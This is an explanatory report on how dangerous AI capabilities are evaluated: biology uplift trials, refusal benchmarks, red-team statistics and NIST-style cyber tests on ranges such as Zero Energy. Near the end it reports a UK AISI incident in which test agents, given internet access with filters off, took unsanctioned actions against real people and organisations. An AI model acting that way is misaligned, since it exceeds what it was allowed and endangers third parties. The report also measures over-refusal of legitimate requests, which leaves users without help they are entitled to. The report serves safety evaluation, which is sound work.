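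Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They treated the effects on different tasks as related, so that each task's estimate draws on the others, and accounted for differences in skill between participants. They estimate that access to the AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this sort by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that the true figure is above 1.

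The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the outcome they registered in advance. The result also depends heavily on pooling across tasks. For the core sequence, fewer people with AI models finished, giving an observed ratio of 0.79, but the statistical model estimates 1.32 because it draws on tasks where the AI group did better. Pooling is reasonable if the tasks are similar, but the DNA task may be a real exception.

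A model could multiply the chance of success in a whole project by more than 2.62. If it multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. The estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence does not suggest that gains compounded in this way in the trial, but they could in a project where a model helps at every step.

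Estimating risk from uplift in a laboratory requires a further judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey in which forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Even with 77 people per group, a trial would be likely to detect a fivefold rise in completion, but the factor of two is an opinion about a chain of events that no trial has measured.

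### Studies on a computer or on paper

Studies without laboratory work are cheaper, and some have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between using the internet alone and using it with models. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming skills usually did one longer computer task each, in only one of the two conditions.

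Accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, above the experts' average of about 22%.

Alternating conditions lets each person serve as their own control, so a study needs fewer participants. But participants may carry what they learn from a model into the next question they answer without it, which would make the uplift look smaller. The larger problem is that the results on written questions come from only ten people, however many questions they answered.

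The models gave no clear benefit on one set of problems, a long virology design exercise in which the internet group scored 58.2% and the model group 53.4%. The researchers gave everyone the scientific paper behind the exercise, and they suspect this removed most of the models' advantage. If so, part of the uplift elsewhere came from helping participants find the right information. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the instructions.

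Developers have also run planning trials, in which people write a plan for a harmful project without carrying it out. According to *LLM Novice Uplift*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 reports trials that found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. The paper criticizes such studies for typically testing one model at a time, and some earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants.

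A study of ten people can detect only very large effects. If researchers split the participants evenly into groups with and without a model and score their plans, the average difference has to be about two standard deviations for an 80% chance of detecting it. If scores are normally distributed, the average person with a model would then have to score higher than about 98% of people without one. Statistically significant results from such small studies also tend to exaggerate the effect, because a small study reaches significance only when the measured difference is large.

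### Why the results can disagree

The age of the models does not explain the difference between the computer-based study and the laboratory trial, because participants in both could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Chance alone is not a convincing explanation either. If the models had multiplied the odds of completing the core sequence by 4.16, about 23% of the model group would have finished, well above the range the trial's results support.

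The most important difference is that participants in the computer-based study could often score by copying a correct reply, while those in the laboratory had to understand the reply, find the materials, carry out the steps and notice when something went wrong. A mistake at any stage of the laboratory work could spoil several days of work.

The written tests also omitted part of what a novice has to do in the lab, because an expert had already identified the problem and worded the question. A beginner whose cells are dying, for example, first has to recognise that they are dying.

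The internet also helped some control groups more than others. Answers to the Virology Capabilities Test are hard to find online, so people using only the internet scored very low. But many videos demonstrate basic laboratory techniques, and 55% of the internet group learned to grow cells without a model or a teacher. This left less room for a model to improve on what people could do with the internet alone.

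Some participants in the computer-based study had experience in evaluating language models or writing prompts. Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training, and their use of the models varied widely. Yet those who used the models most were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more practice might not have closed the gap.

Lack of manual skill is only part of the explanation. Some of the wrong advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the laboratory transcripts concerned which DNA fragments to use, an error that manual skill could not fix. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), also warn against relying on laboratory inexperience for protection, because some misuse needs only basic skills. The results for growing cells partly support them, since researchers had expected beginners to need a mentor for that task. But very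 few people in either group completed the whole sequence, so inexperience was still a serious obstacle under the trial's conditions.

### Cost and delay

A laboratory trial needs a suitable laboratory, materials, independent assessors and months of preparation. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial attended an average of 37 sessions each, for a total of about 22,600 paid hours. With 320 people per group, the same schedule would take about 95,000 hours.

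Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released stronger models. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and participants in the model group could use it from then on. The results therefore cover a mixture of models, though participants did most of the work with the older ones.

No laboratory trial with models from 2026 appears to have been published by mid-November 2026. The closest substitute is Rodriguez and colleagues' comparison of newer models' advice with that of the older models. Such a comparison is quick, but it can't show how much more often people would succeed, because a beginner may still misunderstand good advice or carry it out badly.

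Researchers could shorten the delay by keeping a laboratory, a set of tasks and an approved protocol ready, so that a new trial could start soon after a model's release. They could also run a continuing trial that adds new models as they appear. In that case they would need to keep recruiting for the internet-only group, because search engines and online videos change too.

### Safe tasks and unlike motives

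Hong and colleagues used harmless materials, supplied the laboratory and its stock, simplified the DNA work, and kept the tasks separate, so participants never had to connect them into one project. A real attacker would not have this help, so the completion rates may overstate what a beginner could achieve.

Other conditions made the work harder than it might be for an attacker. Participants had eight weeks, could work only during their sessions, had no access to their models outside the laboratory, and could not message anyone for advice. Someone with a year, a partner and unlimited access might get much further. Nobody knows whether these conditions outweighed the ones that made the work easier, so the completion rates are not estimates of how often an attack would succeed.

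The comparison between the groups is more reliable because both worked under the same conditions. But these conditions can also change the size of the uplift. If a model helps most with finding materials or putting the stages of a project together, a trial that leaves out those tasks will miss that benefit.

Motivation is the hardest condition to reproduce in a trial. The participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol. An attacker may be far more persistent, or may work badly under secrecy and fear of arrest. Persistence could reduce uplift if a determined person would eventually find the answer without a model, or increase it if that person keeps questioning the model long after a paid volunteer would give up. Hong and colleagues found similar levels of frustration and effort in both groups, so their trial gives no sign that the models changed how hard participants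 tried, but it can't show whether the same is true of people who want to cause harm.

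## Testing refusals and access limits

Hong and colleagues ran their trial with the models' safety filters switched off to measure how much the models could help. The public uses such models with the filters on, and may be refused answers that the trial's participants received. Evaluators need a different kind of test to measure the filters' effect.

### Different models, questions and scores

NIST treats measuring a model's abilities and testing its safeguards as separate practices. In a capability test, evaluators try to get the best performance from the model, while in a safeguard test they try to misuse it under realistic conditions, with its protections in place.

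| | Capability test | Safeguard test |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | Safeguards reduced or removed, useful tools connected | The version that users get, with all filters on |
| Questions | Hard problems with a known answer or a rubric | Harmful and legitimate requests, with agreement on which ones the model should refuse |
| Score | Share of problems solved | Share of harmful requests answered, and share of legitimate requests refused |
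| Meaning of a refusal | Missing data | A result |

Evaluators need a version of the model without safeguards to test its capabilities, because refusals would hide what it can do, and a version with safeguards to test the safeguards themselves. The two tests also need different questions. A capability test needs problems that separate strong models from weak ones, while a safeguard test can use easy requests. A safeguard test also needs harmless requests, which a capability test has no reason to include.

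A model's ability to recognise a risky request doesn't predict whether it will refuse. In DualChem, models usually answered questions they had themselves flagged as potentially dual-use, so evaluators have to observe the response itself. NIST suggests testing a model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside the finished product, then comparing the results to see how much each layer of protection contributes. NIST calls the remaining risk "residual risk".

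### Two error rates

A safeguard can fail by letting the model answer a harmful request or by blocking a legitimate one. Evaluators need both error rates, because a model can bring either one to zero by refusing every request or answering every request.

Even a filter with low error rates blocks mostly legitimate users if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1,000 people each send a model one biology request, 5 of the requests are harmful, and the filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of legitimate ones. On average, it blocks about 5 harmful requests and about 10 of the 995 legitimate ones. About two-thirds of the people it blocks therefore made legitimate requests.

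In general, if *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *m* the share of harmful requests that the model answers, and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it refuses, then

legitimate share of blocked requests = *f*(1 − *h*) / [*f*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *m*)*h*].

When harmful requests are rare and the filter catches nearly all of them, most blocked requests are legitimate if *f* is larger than *h*. In the example, most blocked requests would be harmful only if *f* fell from 1% to below about 0.5%. A benchmark can estimate *m* and *f* but not *h*, because its developers choose the mix of requests.

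Blocking ten legitimate requests to stop five harmful ones may be justified if the harm is severe. But the developer can't treat a block as proof of bad intent, for instance by closing the account automatically. NIST suggests scanning for misuse with cheap automated methods, then having people review the flagged requests. In the example, the reviewers would read 15 requests instead of 1,000.

### A graded scale of risk

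*BioTIER*, which SecureBio published in July 2026, measures both error rates. Its 542 prompts fall into three sets, each with its own recommendation about who should get an answer:

| Set | Prompts | Content | General users | Verified researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | The small part of biology most relevant to catastrophic misuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | Research knowledge with notable potential for misuse | Refuse | Answer |
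| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and general questions about sensitive topics | Answer | Answer |

The specialists who wrote the prompts varied the length, tone and directness so that a model can't do well just by reacting to alarming words. The team then had language models rate each prompt for detail, creativity, practicality and implied skill, to check that the collection covered a wide range. A separate label marks prompts about pathogens and toxins that governments regulate, which lets a developer set stricter rules for those.

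The legitimate prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than the risky ones. The researchers attribute this mainly to their choice of topics, since they deliberately set 10 of the 24 legitimate themes close to the boundary with dangerous material. The difference is still a weakness, because a crude filter that refused long, practical requests would do better on this benchmark than with working scientists, who often make such requests.

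Evaluators also have to keep the two error rates separate. A model that refused all 542 prompts would handle 73% of them correctly, because the risky prompts far outnumber the legitimate ones.

### Results for 52 models

The researchers sent each prompt ten times to 52 models from ten developers, as a single message without tools. Three smaller language models then voted on whether each reply contained what the user had asked for. They counted a partial answer with warnings as an answer, and general remarks that avoided the request as a refusal. The three graders agreed about 96% of the time, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

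*BioTIER* reports the share of prompts that each model handled correctly. The table converts those figures into error rates for eight of the models. "Risky" covers both sets of prompts that models should not answer for general users. The researchers retested four models on 2 July 2026.

| Model | Risky requests answered, first run | Risky requests answered, July | Legitimate requests refused, first run |
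|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | – | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.5% | – | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.1% | 5.0% | 11–14% |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.8% | 32.0% | 2–5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | 47.7% | About 2% or less |
| GPT-oss 120B | 52.9% | – | About 2% or less |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.5% | 26.5% | About 2% or less |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.4% | – | About 2% or less |

The models that answered the fewest risky requests also refused the most legitimate ones. Most of those wrongful refusals were on borderline topics, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 would probably refuse far fewer than 23.7% of an average biologist's questions. The low refusal rates for other models may be underestimates, however, because Wintermute and colleagues found higher rates when they tested whole analyses rather than short questions.

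Developers do not protect all their models equally. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, answered 59% of the risky requests, which the researchers attribute to Anthropic's policy of applying its strictest protections to its most capable models. GPT-oss 120B refused more often than any other open-weight model tested, but it still answered more than half of the risky requests.

A model with a high overall refusal rate can still answer risky prompts on a particular topic. One topic, which the researchers chose not to name, accounted for 42–45% of the risky prompts that the four most cautious models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that topic. A developer that looked only at its model's overall refusal rate of 95% would miss this gap.

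The July results show how quickly a safeguard score can go out of date. The share of risky requests that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered fell by 28 percentage points in a few weeks, while GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 answered more than before. Almost all of Gemini's July refusals came from a filter in Google's service, which had produced none in the first run. Evaluators should record the date of a test and, where they can, whether each refusal came from the model or a filter around it.

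Gemini's refusals of legitimate requests hardly changed, and *BioTIER* treats this as evidence that a model can become safer without becoming less useful. That conclusion holds for the 144 legitimate prompts, and most models already answered nearly all of those. It does not cover scientists who legitimately need the dual-use material, and the benchmark counts refusing them as a success.

### Why refusal rates may not track dangerous output

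A model that rarely refuses may still be unable to produce anything dangerous. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared 32 language models' refusals with what the models produced when they complied. They gave each model 631 requests to design a toxic protein and screened the replies computationally. A reply counted as a functional risk if the model complied, the sequence looked biologically plausible, and a classifier predicted it was toxic. The share of requests that led to such a sequence ranged from 0% to 50.7% across models, with a median of 11.4%.

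The researchers then compared this risk score with the refusal rate using a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two scores order the models, from +1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. The correlation was −0.05, or almost no relationship. If refusal rates were a good guide to risk, it would have been strongly negative, because the models that refused most would have produced the fewest sequences of concern. One model refused 42% of the requests and another refused none, yet both had a risk score of about 24%.

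Differences in capability can hide the effect of refusals. Suppose a weak model never refuses, but only 5% of its sequences pass the screen, so its risk score is 5%. A strong model refuses 40% of requests, and 40% of the sequences it does provide pass, so its score is 0.6 × 40% = 24%. The strong model scores higher even though it refuses more. But if it had answered every request and the same share of its sequences had passed, its score would have been 40%, so its refusals reduced the risk.

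The results fit this explanation. Five models refused more than 90% of the requests, and none of them scored above 1.1%. Among the other 27, models that refused more also tended to produce more sequences of concern (correlation +0.47). Capability, measured by how often a model supplied a sequence of usable length, had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the risk score even after the researchers accounted for refusals. Part of that correlation is built in, because only sequences of usable length can pass the screen.

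The near-zero correlation shows that refusal rates can't rank models of different ability by risk, but it doesn't show that refusals are useless. Nine of the 27 models scored below 5% mainly because they were not good enough at writing proteins. A more capable version of one of them could be much riskier even if it refused just as often. Comparing the same model with and without its safeguards would measure the effect of refusals more directly.

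Language models were also poor at spotting the sequences of concern. Quan and colleagues had five models judge 631 replies from one model. The computational screen had flagged 320 of these replies. The best judge flagged 56 of the 320 (17.5%) and raised 49 false alarms, while the other four flagged at most 4 each. Most of the judges could tell whether a reply complied with the request, but assessing the protein requires specialised software. A developer that relies on a general language model to check outputs could therefore miss most of what this screen would flag. Because all the replies came from one model, the 17.5% may not hold for replies from other models.

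The screen may be wrong. It can't establish whether anyone could make the protein, whether it would fold and work as predicted, or how potent it would be. The toxicity classifier uses only the proportions of a sequence's components, so it may flag sequences that only superficially resemble toxins. The results also depend on the cutoffs. Under a stricter standard for plausible folding, one model's risk score fell from 25.2% to 4.8%, although the researchers point out that this standard would also exclude many real toxins. Only laboratory work could settle which predictions are right, and the researchers did none, to avoid creating sequences known to be harmful.

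### Resistance to determined misuse

*BioTIER* uses direct requests in English and does not test how a model responds to attempts to defeat its safeguards, so a high refusal rate shows only how the model responds when someone simply asks. NIST describes current safeguards as often brittle, and few methods exist for judging whether they are adequate under real conditions.

Adversarial testing gives a red team a specific goal and a clear measure of success. NIST recommends choosing people with the relevant expertise and no conflicting incentives, and telling them at least as much about the system as an attacker could learn. If the team has less time or money than the attacker in the threat profile, the developer can compensate by making the task easier. Evaluators should also look for the lowest level of access at which the team succeeds, because safeguards that work in an online service may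 fail against someone who has the model's weights.

A red team's failure to bypass safeguards provides only limited reassurance. If the team makes 100 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% per attempt, at the 95% confidence level. An attacker with that success rate who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A report that the safeguards held is therefore hard to interpret unless it includes the team's skills, time and number of attempts.

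### Access that depends on who is asking

A developer that applies one rule to all users must either block virologists or give dual-use information to everyone. *BioTIER* proposes basing access on the user as well as the topic. Verified scientists with institutional oversight would get answers in the middle set, but only specially vetted researchers who test the protections could access the most dangerous material. NIST's list of possible safeguards also includes limiting risky features to users who are less likely to misuse them.

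Evaluators would have to test such a system with more than one kind of account. The model should refuse the 149 prompts in the middle set when they come from a general user, but answer them when they come from a verified researcher. The published *BioTIER* results use only the rules for general users, so they do not show whether tiered access works.

Verification has two error rates, because it can admit the wrong people and turn away the right ones. In the earlier example, the filter blocked about 5 harmful and 10 legitimate requests. Suppose all 15 concern dual-use topics, and the developer introduces verification. Eight of the ten legitimate users qualify and get their answers, but so does one of the five people with harmful intentions. The system now blocks four harmful requests and two legitimate ones. This is an improvement only if the benefit of helping eight legitimate users outweighs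 the risk of giving one more harmful answer.

*BioTIER* acknowledges that approved users may share their credentials, that institutions differ in how well they supervise users, and that impostors may get through. Verification can also confirm who someone is without revealing what they intend. The paper reports that, as of July 2026, verification by institution existed in neighbouring fields, but nobody had deployed it systematically for AI biosecurity. Evaluators could test verification by having people with realistic but unsuitable credentials apply for access, and by recording how many genuine researchers give up or wait for weeks.

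One company's access rules also do not apply to other companies' models. Only 10 of the 398 risky prompts were refused by every model in at least seven of ten runs. Someone turned away by one service may therefore get an answer from another, though perhaps from a less capable model. Refusal tests are a poor fit for biological AI models that do not take requests in words, so their developers may have to rely more on controlling access.

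Other limits, such as DNA suppliers' checks on orders and legal controls on pathogens, apply after the model has answered. A wrongly answered request may add little risk if these controls stop most people who have the information, but it may add much more if they are weak. A refusal score doesn't measure how strong the controls are, so evaluators have to test them separately.

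## The same procedure in cybersecurity

NIST covers cybersecurity in Appendix E of its AI 800-1 draft. Evaluators in this field also write threat profiles, estimate marginal risk and choose tests, but they start with better data than biology evaluators have. They can also observe many dangerous abilities directly, because a model that breaks into an isolated computer they own uses the same skills as it would in a crime and harms nobody. Biology evaluators spend much of their effort arguing that results on a safe task indicate ability on a dangerous one, and cybersecurity evaluators can often skip that step.

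### Attackers and their bottlenecks

Threat profiles are easier to write in cybersecurity because defenders have published descriptions of attackers and their methods for years. NIST suggests grouping attackers by motive and sophistication. The main groups are state-backed hackers and criminals who want money. Other profiles cover activists and groups that sell access to hacked networks. Evaluators can then separate attackers who use off-the-shelf tools from those who can exploit a zero-day, a vulnerability the people responsible for the software don't yet know about.

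To find where a model could help an attacker, evaluators look for bottlenecks that existing hacking software does not remove. They also have to decide how reliable the model needs to be. Someone testing an attack on their own computer can fail a hundred times without consequence, while someone attacking a closely monitored network may get only one attempt. A model that succeeds 10% of the time could be useful to the first attacker but not the second.

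NIST describes three ways in which a model could increase the harm from cyberattacks:

- **Automation** lets attackers carry out more attacks with the same resources, because the model does time-consuming work such as gathering public information about a target.
- **Attainment** makes each attack more likely to succeed, for instance because the attacker can now use a technique that was previously too expensive.
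- **Accessibility** lets more people attempt an attack, for instance because a model coaches them through each stage.

### Estimating the added harm

Evaluators have little data on biological attacks because such attacks are so rare, whereas cyberattacks happen constantly and many organisations publish figures on what they cost. NIST therefore suggests starting with a baseline, the harm that a category of attack causes now, and estimating how much a model would multiply it. The baseline should include spending on defence and indirect losses, such as revenue lost while systems are down. Some harms, such as damage to national security, are hard to express in money.

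In NIST's worked example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long as before, so the attacker can carry out 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion, then

marginal risk = (1.25 × baseline) − baseline = 0.25 × baseline.

With an invented baseline of $400 million a year, the model would add $100 million.

The effects of the three routes also multiply. Suppose total harm is the number of attackers × attacks per attacker × the success rate × the average damage per success. If a model increases the number of attackers by 20%, attacks per attacker by 25% and the success rate by 10%, total harm rises by 65% (1.2 × 1.25 × 1.1 = 1.65), compared with 55% if the three increases were simply added.

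NIST doubts that the effect is linear even for simple automation. Attackers probably choose easy targets first, so the extra attacks may succeed less often. If they succeed half as often as the existing ones, harm rises by 12.5% instead of 25%. But cheaper attacks could attract more attackers. If their number grows by 10% and nothing else changes, harm rises by 37.5%. More attacks could also overwhelm defenders, which would help every attacker. NIST advises evaluators to work out whether such effects raise or lower the estimate and correct for them, but acknowledges that there is no agreed best method.

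An attacker's capacity also grows faster as more of the work is automated. Automating half of the work doubles the number of possible attacks, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. Going from 80% to 90% doubles capacity, from five times the original to ten. A small improvement in a model that already automates most of the work may therefore matter more than a large improvement in a weak one.

Multiplying a baseline works poorly for rare disasters. NIST's example is worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves and have caused several of the most expensive attacks in history. For these events, NIST goes back to multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood. Evaluators then have to rely on expert judgement and a few past cases, much as they do in biology.

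### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, an AI agent must break into a vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The agent passes if it submits the correct flag within a set number of messages, so a program can score the task without human judgement. Many of these tasks come from competitions for students or security professionals.

Competition puzzles are smaller and simpler than real systems, and are designed to be solvable and entertaining. NIST therefore uses them to compare models with one another or with people, not to estimate how well a model would find real vulnerabilities. If a new model does worse on the puzzles than public models, it is unlikely to be much better at real work. If it fails puzzles that experts solve quickly, it probably can't do real tasks that take experts much longer. Passing supports a weaker conclusion, because real systems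 are larger and may contain no vulnerability that the model can find.

Leading models now pass so many of these tasks that evaluators can no longer rely on failure for reassurance. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

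UK AISI also converts results on its shorter, self-contained tasks into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the longest horizon among leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

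The method is now close to its limit. The suite has only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight cap on computation. Without the cap, success rates are so high that UK AISI can't calculate a horizon. The task times are also uncertain, because it timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

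### Tests on known and unknown vulnerabilities

Evaluators can make a test closer to real work by giving a model software with vulnerabilities that were already known or that the evaluators added. They then compare the model's findings with a list of these flaws. This tests whether the model can find or exploit that kind of flaw in realistic code, but NIST warns that the result may not carry over to other kinds. A model that is good at finding memory management errors may be poor at finding design flaws in a login system.

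Public descriptions of old vulnerabilities can also end up in training data. The technology site noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Memorized answers may explain part of the gap, though the newer vulnerabilities may also be harder.

Another option is to ask a model for new vulnerabilities in real products. The security company Irregular does this in FrontierCyber, where models work on real software and hardware with concrete objectives. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol:

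| Difficulty of the challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

This is much stronger evidence of a real ability than a puzzle score, because the software was not written as a test. The difficulty labels may not describe what is difficult for a model, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The elite challenges still leave room to measure improvement.

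### Simulated networks

A real attack usually links many steps across several computers. To test whether a model can do this, evaluators use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to reach a goal that takes many steps. UK AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network and takes 32 steps, from initial exploration to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

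The range tests whether a model can sustain an attack over many steps, which separate tasks do not measure. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need a success rate of about 96% at each step to finish 30% of its attempts. At 73%, it would almost never finish. Most steps in the range are therefore probably easier than an expert-level puzzle, and much of the difficulty lies in sustaining the attack.

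| Results reported | Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
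| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Completions rose from three to six with a later version in May, but this is weak evidence that the later version was better, since two equally good versions could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

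Completing three attempts in ten would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but on a real network the first failure might alert the defenders.

The Last Ones has no defenders and lacks defensive software that companies often use. A model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

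A failure on a range can be just as hard to interpret. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The version of Mythos Preview tested in April got stuck in the ordinary office network, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

### A harder range, solved on first use

UK AISI then built Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that models solved it the first time the institute used it. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. The run counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra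 and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which also reports that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

The two Astra models no longer differ meaningfully in pass rate on this range, but they still differ in cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. NIST recommends recording such costs to show whether an attack would be worth the attacker's money. At $168 per success, an attacker could afford to try many targets that would not be worth paying a human expert to attack.

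Zero Energy is still easier than a well-defended company network in several ways:

- It has automated protection on individual computers, but no security team and nobody to respond to an intrusion.
- Some of the operating system's built-in protections were off, because they did not work well in the simulation.
- The network is small and has no cloud services or real users.
- A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than UK AISI had intended, though no login details.

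Because of the configuration error, the result is good evidence only of what the models can do from inside a network, not of whether they can break in from outside. The institute plans to test both starting points in the next version.

UK AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget, better software around the model or a human partner could improve it. That applies to the models' abilities in this simulation, and their success rate against a company with an alert security team could well be lower. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, cautions that the result does not show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may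 be more secure than many real ones.

The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so ordinary users would not get the same help. But UK AISI found in July 2026 that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, attackers could within months get similar help from open-weight models, whose safeguards they can remove.

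### Keeping test agents contained

Direct measurement is safe only if the agent stays inside the test environment. NIST's draft assumes "isolated, simulated, or otherwise non-harmful contexts", but several organisations found in 2026 that their tests did not meet this condition.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which the institute gave agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do under permissive conditions. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts took place between 25 and 28 July and failed, and the institute knew of no resulting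 harm.

According to the legal news service Out-Law, the institute thinks the factors that may have contributed included the evaluators' decisions to switch off safeguards and allow internet access, and their failure to tell the agents explicitly what they must not do online. Clearer instructions would help, but evaluators can't rely on instructions alone when they are testing how well an agent gets past barriers.

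UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It had resumed most of its evaluation work by 1 October, after making the changes described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026). It tightened control over internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reviewed the design of the tests and their environments. Outsiders can reasonably expect these precautions and a sound scoring method from anyone who tests a capable agent.

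Containment makes a test less realistic, because real attackers have the internet. UK AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, which may have made the task harder for the models. Evaluators can recover some realism by building copies of online services inside the test environment. NIST suggests doing the same in biology by connecting models to sandboxed versions of services such as DNA suppliers, so that an agent can place an order without anyone making the DNA.

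### Protecting AI systems and measuring what they can attack

NIST has other guidance on AI and cybersecurity that evaluators could easily mistake for advice on capability tests. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, or Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The profile is meant for a broad range of organisations, not mainly for model developers.

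The profile covers protecting an organisation's AI systems, along with two areas that NIST calls Defend and Thwart. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Defend covers the use of AI in cyber defence, including the risks of relying on it, and Thwart covers resilience against attackers who use AI to scale up, automate or hide their attacks. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026, and the finished profile will link its advice to the AI RMF.

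NIST is also writing control overlays for securing AI systems. A control is a specific security measure, such as a limit on who can log in, and NIST publishes a large catalogue of them as SP 800-53. An overlay adapts controls from the catalogue to a particular situation. A January 2026 outline (NIST, 2026) covers organisations that use predictive AI and assumes they already have a cybersecurity programme. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, the overlays complement the profile and support adoption of the AI RMF.

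A hospital could use these documents to protect its chatbot and patient data, but not to find out whether the underlying model could break into another organisation's network. Even a very well protected model can be dangerous in the hands of an authorised user. Evaluators need AI 800-1 and tests like those above to measure a model's ability to attack.

The two kinds of work do affect each other. NIST points out that people who want to misuse a model for hacking may also be able to hack its developer, so a developer whose model does well on a cyber range has more reason to protect its weights. Capability results can also help other organisations decide which attacks to prepare for under Thwart.

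### Comparison with biology

| | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | Often possible on isolated systems | Rarely possible for the most dangerous work, so evaluators use safer tasks |
| Automatic scoring | Common; the agent finds the flag or gains control | Possible for questions and computer tasks; laboratory work needs assessors |
| Baseline data | Many real attacks with published costs, though incomplete | Very few attacks |
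| Speed of feedback | Hours or days for a test, then evidence from real attacks after release | Weeks or months for a laboratory trial, and little evidence from real misuse |
| Physical bottlenecks | Few; attackers can copy and repeat an automated attack | Materials, equipment and manual work limit each attempt |

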